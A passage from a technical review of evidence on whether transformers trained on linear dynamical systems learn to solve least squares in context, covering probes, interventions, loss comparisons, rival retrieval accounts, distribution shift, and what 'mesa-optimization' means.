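using the old value of $r$ in both updates. One attention head can handle each update, apart from the penalty term, which is just a scaled copy of $r$. Earlier tokens again contribute only raw observations, so the causal mask causes no bias. After $k$ layers, $p$ is the prediction after $k$ full gradient steps on the regularized objective. The tokens need four slots, for $p$, $r$, $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$. The input tokens of the six-layer linear network have just the right form, with one empty slot, two copies of the current observation and one of the previous.

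In the rotation example with $\alpha=1$ and no penalty, the two designs have different intermediate activations but produce the same answer. The table gives the first coordinate of the prediction slot in a four-layer network, where the correct value is $-1$. The second coordinate is always zero.

| After layer | Precondition first, predict last | One gradient step per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
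| 2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.875 |
| 4 | −0.9375 | −0.9375 |

Probing the intermediate layers can distinguish these designs, even though comparing their final predictions cannot. The trained networks look more like the right-hand column.

The probe for the preconditioned input could improve with depth in this design too, although no layer stores $A_t^{-1}s_t$. The vector $r$ shrinks fastest along the eigenvectors of $A_t$ with large eigenvalues, so what remains lies mostly along those with small eigenvalues, where $A_t^{-1}s_t$ is also large. For example, if $s_t$ has components of equal size along ten eigenvectors with eigenvalues $0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, and $\alpha=1$, then after one layer a probe that combines $s_t$ with $r$ explains 65% of what $s_t$ alone leaves unexplained, and after five layers it explains 98%. So "descending the objective" and "improving the conditioning" may be two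 descriptions of one procedure. The probe results are compatible with this, but also with a network that runs two procedures side by side, and they do not show that the trained networks use these particular updates.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The probe is almost certain to decode the next observation from the last layer, since the network's own prediction is a linear readout of that layer. Gradual improvement over the earlier layers is also unsurprising, because any predictor that refines its answer over several layers would show it, whether or not it uses least squares. The probe results are evidence that the computation is spread over the layers, and they rule out designs that make the whole prediction at the end.

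The preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$ is a more specific target, because a predictor that copies what followed similar observations has no obvious use for it. This probe also works less well, and barely improves with depth, in a network trained on sequences that all share one $W$. But the probe may do some of the computation itself. Attention layers that use the observations as keys and values can easily produce vectors such as $A_ts_t$ and $A_t^2s_t$, and a linear regression can combine these into an approximation of $A_t^{-1}s_t$ even if the network never computes it.

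Fitting a new probe for every layer can also hide a difference between the trained model and Proposition 2, in which each layer reads the preconditioned input from the slot where the previous layer left it. Separate probes would succeed equally well if the information were in a different place after every layer. Fitting a probe on one layer and applying it unchanged to the next would test whether the location stays the same.

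Even a nearly perfect probe may not show how a network uses the quantity it decodes. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a hidden process with three states. The best predictor must track the probabilities of the three states, and a probe fitted by ordinary least squares recovered these probabilities almost perfectly. But when Emneby and colleagues changed the activations along the probe's directions, as if the probabilities had changed, the network's output barely moved. They repeated this with ridge regression probes, choosing the penalty that made the intervention work best. The decoding error was about 40 times larger than with ordinary least squares, but the output after the intervention was about 100 times closer to the correct one.

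The formula for the probe's weights explains this. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and a large $\lambda$ here means a strong penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight because of a tiny covariance. In the small transformer, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Testing the probe on new data did not reveal the problem, since the unpenalized probe still decoded about ten times better there. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. Intervening with the unpenalized probe had no more effect on the error than not intervening, while the ridge probe roughly halved it.

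Von Oswald and colleagues also fitted their probes by linear regression and do not mention a penalty. Their networks may still use the preconditioned input. In both models that Emneby and colleagues studied, the right directions did steer the output, but the unpenalized probe had given the wrong ones. An intervention along an unpenalized probe could therefore fail even if the network relies on the quantity.

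An intervention would have an unusually precise expected result for least squares, because the experimenter can compute $A_t$ and $B$ for every sequence. In Proposition 2, adding a vector $\delta$ to the preconditioned input just before the last layer must change the prediction by $B\delta$. If preconditioning layers remain, they shrink $\delta$ as they would any error. In the rotation example, adding $0.1\,s_3$ before the last layer should change the prediction by $(-0.05,0)$, and adding it one layer earlier should have half that effect. An earlier change has a larger effect in the design with one gradient step per layer, where adding $0.1\,s_3$ to $r$ changes the prediction by $(-0.05,0)$ before the last layer and by $(-0.075,0)$ one layer earlier. The experiment could show whether the network uses the quantity and which of the two designs it resembles.

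Token binding allows a similar test. One could overwrite the copied observation in a single token after the first layer, which changes one input in the context's training set. Refitting least squares with the altered pair then gives the expected change in each later prediction.

After either intervention, the remaining layers have to run again, because an intermediate result such as $A_t^{-1}s_t$ affects the output through the attention layers that follow. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removed a probe's main direction from the hidden states, with random directions as a control, but passed the altered states only through the final decoder. That shows whether the decoder depends on the direction, but it would miss an effect that passes through later attention layers. Von Oswald and colleagues report no intervention on either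 of the quantities they decoded, though they did replace whole attention layers and compare the network's predictions with those of explicit algorithms.

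## Comparing predictions and replacing layers

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the losses of their trained networks with those of explicit algorithms at every context length.

### Loss curves

A single linear attention layer matches one gradient step at every length. Six linear attention layers that receive ready-made pairs have almost the same loss curve as six steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The match also holds for standard transformers, which have softmax attention, MLPs and normalization and receive raw observations. On fully observed linear systems, the losses of a three-layer and a seven-layer transformer nearly coincide with those of three and seven steps.

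The seven steps consist of six Chebyshev iterations and a final gradient step. The explicit algorithm starts from ready-made pairs, while the transformer needs its first layer to bind tokens into pairs. That leaves six attention layers for seven steps, so layers and steps cannot correspond one to one. Each layer has four heads and an MLP, which may allow six layers to carry out all seven steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the algorithm's coefficients to minimize its own prediction error, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the match between the two more convincing. Seven steps have more than a dozen coefficients, which could easily be tuned to fit a curve that falls smoothly over 50 positions. Because the coefficients were all chosen for accuracy, none were left to adjust to improve the match, and the algorithm's curve could easily have differed from the transformer's.

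However, training minimizes the transformer's error on the same kind of sequences, so the two losses could also agree because both are close to the lowest possible. The three-layer comparison is more informative because three steps end further from the least-squares solution than seven do, and the three-layer transformer falls short of it by about as much as the three steps do.

For the two harder tasks, the algorithm received a window of past observations under partial observation and the true $f(s_t)$ under nonlinear dynamics. Seven steps on these features again match the losses of seven-layer transformers well. But the transformers have to compute the features themselves, so the losses could also agree if their features were imperfect and their fitting was better than seven steps of the algorithm.

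### Different predictions with the same loss

A loss curve shows only the average loss at each position, and very different predictions can have the same average loss. In the rotation example, one gradient step of size 1 multiplies the correct prediction by 0.5 if the current observation lies along $s_3$, and by 1.5 if it is perpendicular to $s_3$. An algorithm that always predicts half the correct vector has the same squared error as the gradient step for every current observation, even though the gradient step's prediction is three times as large as the algorithm's in the perpendicular case.

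Deqing Fu and colleagues used stricter comparisons in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. For every layer, they trained a new readout to turn the layer's activations into predictions. They then computed the cosine similarity between the errors of these predictions and those of an explicit algorithm after a given number of steps. This similarity is low when two methods have equal losses but unrelated errors. They also fitted a weight vector to the network's answers to different queries in the same context, and compared it with the algorithm's weight vector.

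By both measures, the middle layers closely follow an iterative form of Newton's method. With $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, it improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$ by

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2 .$$

Each Newton iteration squares the remaining error. Starting from $M_0=I$ in the rotation example, the error along $s_3$ would shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, whereas each layer of Proposition 2 halves it. Between layers 3 and 9, each transformer layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The last few layers match exact least squares, but this is little evidence of which method the transformer uses, because every convergent algorithm reaches that solution.

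Gradient descent with a fixed step size could also match the later layers, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. On ill-conditioned prompts, with half the eigenvalues of the input covariance at 100 and half at 1, the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

Conjugate gradients also converged more slowly than the transformer. Proposition 2 provides one multiplication by $S$ per layer, and conjugate gradients come close to the best that any method can do with one such multiplication per step. The trained layers therefore seem to do more in that regression task than Proposition 2 allows. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, tracked the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not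 necessarily Newton's method.

Fu and colleagues' result does not contradict the loss curves of von Oswald and colleagues, who used different data and did not compare their networks with Newton's method. In a noisy task, the noise sets a minimum loss, and near that minimum a more precise solver gains almost nothing. GD++ is also both a form of gradient descent and a second-order method, so the two labels are not exclusive. But the regression experiments show that a trained transformer may solve least squares by a different method from the one in Proposition 2. Telling the methods apart on sequence prediction would require comparing individual errors layer by layer, as Fu and colleagues did for regression.

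### What a better layer shows

A single mesa-layer that receives ready-made pairs has a much lower loss than a single linear attention layer. Six linear attention layers come close to the mesa-layer's loss but do not match it. Among networks that receive raw observations, a two-layer hybrid softmax-mesa model performs best, outperforming the seven-layer softmax transformer with far fewer parameters. Networks with two mesa-layers and no softmax attention generally do worse than the hybrid, which fits with their weaker token binding.

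As softmax transformers get deeper, their loss approaches that of the hybrid. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as further evidence that the deep networks approximate a least-squares solver.

The mesa-layer improved on ordinary attention, as the hypothesis predicted, but other accounts predict the same result. If the seven-layer transformer instead predicted by retrieving similar past observations, a mesa-layer would still lower the loss, because least squares is a very good estimator for the linear systems that generate the data. The loss would probably fall by more than if the transformer already solved least squares. A mesa-layer that didn't help would have counted against the hypothesis, but the improvement shows only that solving least squares is useful for the task, which was already likely from the way the sequences are generated. The hybrid was also trained from scratch, so it shares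 no trained weights with the transformer it outperforms.

A closer test would freeze the first layer of a trained transformer, replace the later layers with a least-squares solver, and train only the projections into and out of the solver. The projections would be trained to match the original transformer's predictions instead of the true next observations. An exact solver might fail to match these predictions because it is more accurate than the transformer, so a solver that stops after a set number of steps would be better. If it reproduced the transformer's individual errors on new sequences, that would be evidence about how the transformer itself makes predictions.

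### Replacing softmax attention in a trained network

In another experiment, von Oswald and colleagues replaced layers of trained transformers to test whether softmax attention behaves like the linear attention that both propositions assume. They trained softmax transformers on fully observed systems with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 dimensions, each with a context four times as long as the dimension. They then recorded the inputs and outputs of one attention layer and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs. Finally, they replaced the original layer with the linear one, left everything else unchanged and measured the loss.

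At high dimensions, the network performs almost as well when a linear layer replaces one of its softmax layers, and the approximation improves as the dimension grows. The first layer is the exception at every size, which fits its role in token binding. In a small two-layer example, the weights of the linear replacement also looked much like those of the softmax layer.

Softmax attention can behave almost linearly because $\exp(z)$ is close to $1+z$ when $z$ is small. If the dot products between keys and queries are all small, a softmax layer weights each value by roughly a constant plus a multiple of its dot product. Apart from the normalization, the layer's output is then roughly a plain average of the values plus linear attention.

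This evidence is better than the evidence from the hybrid because it concerns layers that training produced. It removes an objection to the least-squares account, that the propositions describe a kind of attention real transformers do not use. But linear attention can run many algorithms, including the biased stack of Ding and colleagues. The experiment also replaces one layer at a time, so it does not show that a network would still work with all its later layers replaced. The match is best at 40 and 60 dimensions, while the probes and loss curves come from networks with observations of ten dimensions or fewer.

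### Retrieval instead of regression

The main rival in the literature is the full induction head. After token binding, its second layer predicts a weighted average of what followed earlier observations:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,s_{t'}^\top s_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{t-1}\exp(\beta\,s_u^\top s_t)} .$$

With a large $\beta$, this copies the successor of the single best match. With a smaller $\beta$, it averages the successors of several matches, which statisticians call kernel regression. The weights are always positive and add up to one. In the rotation example, the possible successors are $s_2=(0.5,\,0.866)$ and $s_3=(-0.5,\,0.866)$, and the correct prediction is $(-1,0)$.

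| Method | Weight on $s_2$ | Weight on $s_3$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match ($\beta\to\infty$) | 0 | 1 | $(-0.5,\,0.866)$ |
| Kernel regression ($\beta=1$) | 0.27 | 0.73 | $(-0.23,\,0.866)$ |
| One gradient step | −0.5 | 0.5 | $(-0.5,\,0)$ |
| Least squares | −1 | 1 | $(-1,\,0)$ |

No value of $\beta$ helps, because every average of $s_2$ and $s_3$ lies on the line between them. Least squares can use negative weights because it assumes linear dynamics, under which an earlier observation that points away from the current one is as informative as one that points towards it.

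Retrieval gets worse as the dimension grows because good matches become rare. Among 16 independent random directions in 4 dimensions, the best match to a new one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Among 240 directions in 60 dimensions, that similarity falls to about 0.35, even though the context is still four times the dimension. To keep the matches equally good, the context would have to grow exponentially with the dimension.

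Least squares does not have this difficulty, because a context four times as long as the dimension always gives about four equations per entry of $W$.

Von Oswald and colleagues confirmed this by implementing both methods explicitly. They chose the best $\beta$ for each dimension and the best penalty for least squares. Least squares always had the lower loss. Its loss depended only weakly on the dimension, while the loss of kernel regression rose with it. Loss comparisons are more decisive here than in the match with Proposition 2, because a low loss rules out algorithms that cannot reach it, even though many others can.

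It excludes only this particular formula applied to raw observations. An attention layer can also rescale its output, and a second head can subtract the plain average of the successors. With those additions and a small $\beta$, the formula approximates the gradient step of Proposition 1, because $\exp(z)$ is then almost $1+z$. The same two-layer circuit can therefore act as an induction head or a one-step learner, depending on its settings. The accounts differ most on what a deep network does next, because retrieval does not need further layers that correct the conditioning.

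Induction heads can also use partial matches when predicting discrete sequences. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the last two tokens determine the probabilities of the next one, with different probabilities for each sequence. The trained second layer gives weight to earlier places where only one of the two tokens matches, as well as to full matches. In their construction, a place with $m$ matching tokens gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, which reduces to counting exact matches only when $\beta$ is very large.

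Soft matching helps when full matches are rare, for a similar reason that a penalty helps least squares with few pairs. It does not make up for retrieval's shortfall in the linear systems, because von Oswald and colleagues had already tuned $\beta$ there. But in one clear case from the experiments, different mechanisms reach equal losses. On chains whose probabilities are unrelated across contexts, soft matching comes close to the best possible predictor. So does a circuit that counts only exact matches and adds a constant to every count, which it gets by attending to a fixed token at the start of the sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore checked the attention weights as well as the predictions, and found that trained networks use soft matching without the fixed token and exact matching with it.

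### Counting transitions

Work on dynamical systems has also found token binding followed by something other than least squares. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on a single measured variable from one system. They divided the variable's range into bins and represented each bin as a token. They tested the network on a different system without retraining, and repeated this for 100 pairs of systems. The networks forecast the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines did.

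On their account, the network first combines several past values to make up for the variables it does not receive. Dynamicists call this delay embedding, and it resembles the longer windows that von Oswald and colleagues found under partial observation. The network then estimates how often each combination leads to each of the others, without using a linear map from one observation to the next. The resulting table of transition probabilities approximates the system's transfer operator, which describes how a distribution of states evolves.

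The evidence for the first step is that the network's predictions depend on more past values when the test system has a higher intrinsic dimension, although the input is always a single variable. For the second step, Bao and colleagues pooled the network's predictions over all contexts with the same recent tokens and built a transition table from them. The table's leading eigenvalues closely match those of the true system. The error also falls in inverse proportion to the context length, as expected for a method that counts transitions.

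Neither result distinguishes counting from other methods. Any accurate predictor would give a table close to the true one when its predictions are pooled this way, and the error that least squares adds to the unavoidable noise also falls roughly as one over the context length. Counting is plausible for a few binned variables, where states recur often enough to count. With ten continuous coordinates a table is impractical, since even four bins per coordinate make about a million cells. Transformers may well learn to count in the first setting and to fit a linear map in the second.

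A more general explanation is that the transformer does Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the systems that could have produced the context, weighted by their probability. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the algorithm they found as inference under the correct prior. That is not quite right for their main task, because the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which doesn't account for $W$ being orthogonal. A Bayesian predictor with the true prior would have a lower loss than least squares. The seven-layer transformer does not reach the loss of the hybrid, so there is no sign that it uses the true prior.

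Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, propose using noise that is correlated over time to distinguish the two principles. A Bayesian predictor can model the correlation, but a method that treats the errors as independent cannot. However, their theoretical stand-in for a transformer predicts a shrunken average of past observations instead of fitting a map from each observation to the next. Testing the least-squares account with correlated noise would require comparing a trained transformer with an actual least-squares fit and with the Bayesian predictor, on sequences where their losses differ clearly.

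## Changing the training data and the task

Von Oswald and colleagues tested two predictions. If trained transformers fit a linear model to their context because the task requires it, the signs of fitting should disappear when the task no longer requires it. A network that has learned to fit should also make predictable mistakes on data unlike its training sequences.

### One matrix for all sequences

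In the first control, every training sequence follows the same orthogonal matrix $W$ and only the starting state differs, so training can store $W$ in the network's weights.

The trained networks reach very low error within the first few elements of a sequence. A single linear attention layer does far better than one gradient step. That step cannot have started from $\Phi_0=W$, because it would then have been about as accurate as the noise allows. All the trained networks, including a single mesa-layer, beat the explicit optimization algorithms. The weights look less structured than in the main experiments, and the probe for the preconditioned input works poorly and hardly improves with depth.

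The change in the weights is weak evidence, because a shared $W$ breaks the symmetry that favours scaled identity blocks, and the blocks should then disappear whatever algorithm the network runs. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, a shared starting vector was enough to make the blocks dense, although the layer still had to learn $W$ from its context.

The probe result is more informative. The preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$ depends only on the observations, so one can compute it for these sequences too, and it still correlates with $s_t$. If the probe had succeeded in the main experiments only because of that correlation, it should have done about as well here. So the layers of the main networks probably add something. The control doesn't show whether they add the preconditioned input itself or only ingredients for the probe to combine. It is also weak evidence about the choice of algorithm,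 since a network with $W$ in its weights doesn't need retrieval or Bayesian inference about $W$ either.

### Contracting dynamics

The second control still uses a different $W$ for every sequence, but $W$ is no longer orthogonal. Von Oswald and colleagues drew matrices with Gaussian entries and restricted their eigenvalues to between 0.3 and 0.9, so the state eventually shrinks. Such a matrix can still stretch some vectors for a few steps. About 2% of the sequences reached very large values, and the researchers clipped these to the range from −2 to 2.

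Contraction can make the regression problem much worse conditioned. A long rotation in a plane covers all directions equally, so without a penalty term the condition number of $A_t$ approaches 1. If two perpendicular components instead start at the same size and are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, the observations point in similar directions until they fade, and the condition number approaches 33.

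The main findings persist. A single linear attention layer matches one gradient step, and its weights have the pattern of Proposition 1. In deeper linear networks, the loss falls with depth, and the preconditioned input becomes easier to decode from layer to layer. Proposition 2 again describes the six-layer network's loss, and the mesa-layer has the lowest loss. The clean weights are again unsurprising, because Gaussian matrices have no preferred direction either. The other results, which von Oswald and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the signs of fitting depend on whether $W$ changes between sequences, not on whether the states keep their length.

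### Between one matrix and millions

In the main experiments, each batch contains 256 sequences, each with its own $W$, and training lasts up to 10,000 steps, so the network is trained on up to 2.6 million matrices. With a smaller, fixed set of matrices, a network could store them all and use the context only to identify the right one. Without noise, one transition is enough to identify it, whereas least squares needs ten transitions in ten dimensions. Such a network would have a low loss very early in the sequence but would fail on any new $W$.

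Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied such a choice with Markov chains instead of linear systems. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ ten-state chains. A network can estimate the transition probabilities from the context, which also works for new chains, or identify which of the $K$ chains produced the context and use that chain's stored probabilities.

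Which of these a network learns depends on $K$ and on the length of training. When $K is below a lower threshold, the networks memorize the chains. When $K$ is above an upper threshold, they learn to estimate the probabilities and keep doing so. Between the two thresholds, they first learn to estimate, then switch to memorizing and lose the ability to handle new chains. The first stage lasts longer when $K$ is closer to the upper threshold.

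Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over a batch. The networks that estimate use an induction head, while those that memorize summarize the whole sequence and use the summary to adjust what later layers compute. In both, the first layer attends to the preceding state, so token binding is compatible with memorization as well as with retrieval and least squares.

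It is not clear where such thresholds would lie for linear systems. With millions of matrices, each used once, memorization is very unlikely to explain the main results. But the fixed-$W$ control covers only the opposite extreme. A network trained on a hundred or a thousand matrices might mix the two strategies or switch from one to the other during training.

### Regression prompts without retraining

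Von Oswald and colleagues then tested seven-layer transformers, which they had trained only on linear dynamics, on a different task. The prompts have the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, where $y_i=Wx_i$ for a new orthogonal $W$ and each $x_i$ is an independent Gaussian vector. Unlike in the training sequences, $x_{i+1}$ does not depend on the element before it, $y_i$. They measured the error only at positions where the next element is a target $y_i$.

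The error falls as the prompt gets longer, so the networks can use the pairs without retraining. They do worse than a regression method would. Under the least-squares account, this is because token binding depends on position and so joins every element to the one before it. This creates the $n$ correct pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ but also $n-1$ false pairs $(y_i,x_{i+1})$.

In a long prompt, the false pairs halve the least-squares prediction. The vectors $y_i$ have the same length as the $x_i$, and both now serve as inputs. The sum of input times input therefore approaches $2nI$, while the sum of target times input approaches $nW$ because the products from the false pairs average out. The fitted map approaches $W/2$, so the squared error levels off at a quarter of the error from predicting zero.

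In a short prompt, false pairs can be worse than no data. Suppose $W$ is the 60-degree rotation, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $y_1=(0.5,\,0.866)$, and $x_2$ is equally likely to be $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Predicting zero for $Wx_2$ gives a squared error of 1. Least squares without a penalty also fits the false pair $(y_1, x_2)$, so it finds the map that takes $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $y_1$ to $x_2$. Its squared error is 0.36 when $x_2=(0,1)$ and 4.98 when $x_2=(0,-1)$, or 2.67 on average. With a penalty of 1, the average is 1.23, which is still worse than predicting zero. The loss should therefore rise at the start of the prompt and fall later.

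Both the trained transformers and an explicit least-squares fit to the same mixture of correct and false pairs show this early rise in error, and their error curves are similar. Language models also sometimes get worse over the first few examples in a prompt, an effect known as early ascent. Von Oswald and colleagues propose false pairs as one cause, but their evidence comes from the small transformers.

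This is a good test because it checks for a particular mistake, not just a low error. But the early rise in error alone does not rule out retrieval, because after one pair, a plain average of the two available successors, $y_1$ and $x_2$, has an expected squared error about 1.5 times that of predicting zero. The later part of the curve distinguishes the methods better, since retrieval improves only slowly in ten dimensions.

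### A separator and a prefix

To reduce the damage, von Oswald and colleagues inserted a separator token $u$ after every pair, so the prompt becomes $x_1,y_1,u,x_2,y_2,u,\dots$. They trained this one vector on the regression loss for 5,000 steps and left the network's weights unchanged. Performance improved considerably. A trained prefix of 20 tokens seemed to improve it further, mainly for the first few pairs.

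The least-squares account explains only part of the separator's effect. The separator replaces each false pair $(y_i,x_{i+1})$ with two others, $(y_i,u)$ and $(u,x_{i+1})$, so the unpredictable targets $x_{i+1}$ share a single input. In the rotation example, a separator equal to zero would lower the average error after one pair from 2.67 to 1.33. But each $y_i$ is still an input with a wrong target, so in a long prompt the fitted map would still be no better than $W/2$. If the trained separator does better, it must also change the binding or reduce the weight that later layers give to the tokens containing it.

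The prefix fits the account more easily. Its tokens add a fixed amount to each of the two summary statistics in every prompt, which acts as an adjustable penalty and a starting guess. Their influence fades as real pairs accumulate, which would explain why they help most early in the sequence.

The hybrid softmax-mesa model also does poorly on plain regression prompts and improves with the separator and the prefix. Since this model contains an exact solver, its poor performance must come from the regression problem it sets up, not from a failure to solve it.

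### Two tasks in one context

Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the transformers two regression tasks in a row, with pairs from one matrix $W_1$ followed by pairs from another, $W_2$. The transformers could learn the second task too, although no training sequence had contained such a switch.

Least squares predicts this, but it also predicts a slow recovery. Ignoring the false pairs, after $N$ pairs from the first task and $m$ from the second, the fitted map is roughly

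$$\frac{N W_1+m W_2}{N+m}.$$

Right after the switch, the squared error is about twice that of predicting zero. When the context holds as many pairs from the second task as from the first, the error is still half that of predicting zero. A network that recovered much faster would need some way to discount old data, such as the forget gates in later versions of the mesa-layer. Measuring how fast the network recovers is therefore a stricter test than checking whether it recovers.

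*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) measured such interference in more detail, but in transformers trained on regression prompts. Each task has two-dimensional inputs $x$ and is either linear, $y=w^\top x$, or quadratic, with the squared coordinates in place of $x$. Each training prompt contained only one kind of task. At test time, the prompt began with up to 20 examples of one kind and then switched to the other.

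More linear examples before the switch generally led to larger errors on the quadratic task. Further quadratic examples lowered the error, with diminishing returns. This pattern is consistent with a least-squares solver, because a fit to the whole context should show it too. Recovery also depended on the training schedule, which is more informative. Networks trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest on quadratic ones, while networks trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least.

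A network that applied a fixed regression rule would give the same answer to the same prompt however it was trained, so at least one of these networks must run something more specific to its training. The networks trained on quadratic functions last had become noticeably worse at linear ones, so they may recover quickly simply because they treat almost any prompt as quadratic. Rød and colleagues did not compare their networks with closed-form regression, so we cannot tell how much of the interference would also appear in an ordinary regression fit.

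### Inputs outside the training subspace

The most direct challenge is Hill, Eyre and Creager's *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers on noiseless regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. In one experiment, they drew all the training inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace, then tested the networks on inputs from that subspace, from the ten dimensions perpendicular to it, and from the whole space. In another, they restricted the regression vectors $w$ to a subspace instead of the inputs.

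Ordinary least squares works equally well in either subspace. It needs 10 examples when the inputs lie in 10 dimensions and 20 when they cover the whole space. The transformers made accurate predictions only on prompts similar to their training prompts. Even on those, their error leveled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how the transformers generalize.

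They also examined the residual stream just before the final readout and found what they call a spectral signature. For prompts from the training distribution, a few directions account for most of the variation in the activations, and the top two (the top two singular vectors) tend to be the same from prompt to prompt. For unfamiliar prompts, the variation is spread over more directions, which are less stable. The strength of the signature correlates highly with low loss.

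The signature helps to predict when a network will fail, but a network tuned to solve least squares in one subspace could have such a signature too. Failure outside the subspace does not exclude such a solver either. Consider a single linear attention layer that predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top Mx,$$

where training adjusts the matrix $M$. If $M$ is a multiple of the identity, this is one gradient step from zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to $M$ is a sum of multiples of $x_ix^\top$. If all training inputs lie in one subspace, plain gradient descent never changes how $M$ acts on the perpendicular directions. Starting from weights near zero, the layer could learn an exact gradient step for the training inputs and still predict almost zero for perpendicular ones.

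When the restriction applies to $w$, a model can fail because it was trained well. If $w$ always lies in a known ten-dimensional subspace during training, the best predictor uses that fact and needs ten examples, while ordinary least squares needs 20. This predictor still minimizes squared error, but with an infinite penalty on components of $w$ outside the subspace. If $w$ is perpendicular to the subspace in a test prompt, the predictor fails no matter how many examples it receives. Hill and colleagues found very similar results for restricted inputs and restricted $w$.

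These experiments are strong evidence against the broad claim that transformers learn least squares as an all-purpose procedure. They are much weaker evidence against the algorithms that von Oswald and colleagues reconstructed, whose coefficients are part of the trained weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also used different sequences, generated from a random orthogonal $W$ and a Gaussian starting state. These sequences leave no direction unused, so training on them creates no blind subspace of this kind. A more direct test would compare a trained network with its own reconstructed algorithm on unfamiliar data and check whether the two fail in the same way.

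### Tuned and general solvers

The earlier regression experiments by von Oswald and colleagues included a small test of this kind. A trained linear layer and a gradient step both got worse on unusually large inputs. Exact least squares without a penalty would not have been affected, because scaling the inputs and targets together leaves the fitted map unchanged.

A deeper stack with fixed coefficients could fail more severely. Suppose the eigenvalues of $A_t$ are close to 49 and each layer performs a Richardson iteration with step size 0.02. Each layer then reduces the error to about 2% of its previous size. Doubling all the observations multiplies the eigenvalues by four, and each layer now multiplies the error by almost three. Normalization in a full transformer might prevent this. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the efficiency of the learned algorithms to coefficients precisely tuned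 to the training sequences, but this tuning also makes the algorithms fragile.

A limited number of layers also explains some of the error on familiar prompts. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, the transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, normalized so that predicting zero gives an error of 1. Least squares has no error in either case. With 40 Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, the condition number is typically around 34, and eleven well-tuned Chebyshev iterations reduce the squared error to at most about 0.002. An error of 0.0006 from a 12-layer network is therefore compatible with an iterative solver whose number of steps is limited by the number of layers.

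Factors other than depth may also limit accuracy. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' mean squared error leveled off at $10^{-5}$ even when the examples fully determined the answer, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. Transformers also had difficulty learning to multiply two vectors entry by entry with high precision. Every step in the propositions multiplies activations, so imprecise products would limit accuracy even in a network with enough layers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also cautions that results from simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers, and that a network able to express a precise algorithm may not learn it.

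Changing the training target can bring a network closer to a general solver. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with causal linear attention that computes the closed-form least-squares estimate. In a numerical example, a network trained to output that estimate, with a penalty that favours sparse weights, uses the construction. Next-element prediction rewards a low average error on the training sequences and does not require the right answer on others. A network can reach a low error with a few iterations and coefficients suited to those sequences. The transfer and distribution-shift results best support this kind of solver.

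## Whether this is mesa-optimization

When someone says that a trained transformer does mesa-optimization, they may mean that its predictions equal those of an optimizer, that its layers carry out an optimization algorithm, or that it is a mesa-optimizer as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines the term. These claims need different evidence, and some of the disagreement about the word comes from mixing them up.

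Three small programs show the difference. Each receives the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and returns a single number.

- The averaging program adds the numbers and divides by three, which gives 5.
- The descent program starts with a guess of 0. At each step it adds up the differences between the data and its guess, then moves the guess by a sixth of that sum. Its guesses are 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, approaching 5.
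- The general program also receives a loss function, and looks for the number with the lowest total loss. For squared differences it returns 5, and for absolute differences it returns 4.

The mean minimizes the sum of squared differences, so with that loss all three programs reach the same answer, and we can't tell them apart by their outputs. The averaging program runs no optimization algorithm. The descent program runs gradient descent, but only for the one loss whose derivative is written into its code. Only the general program contains an objective that one could swap for another.

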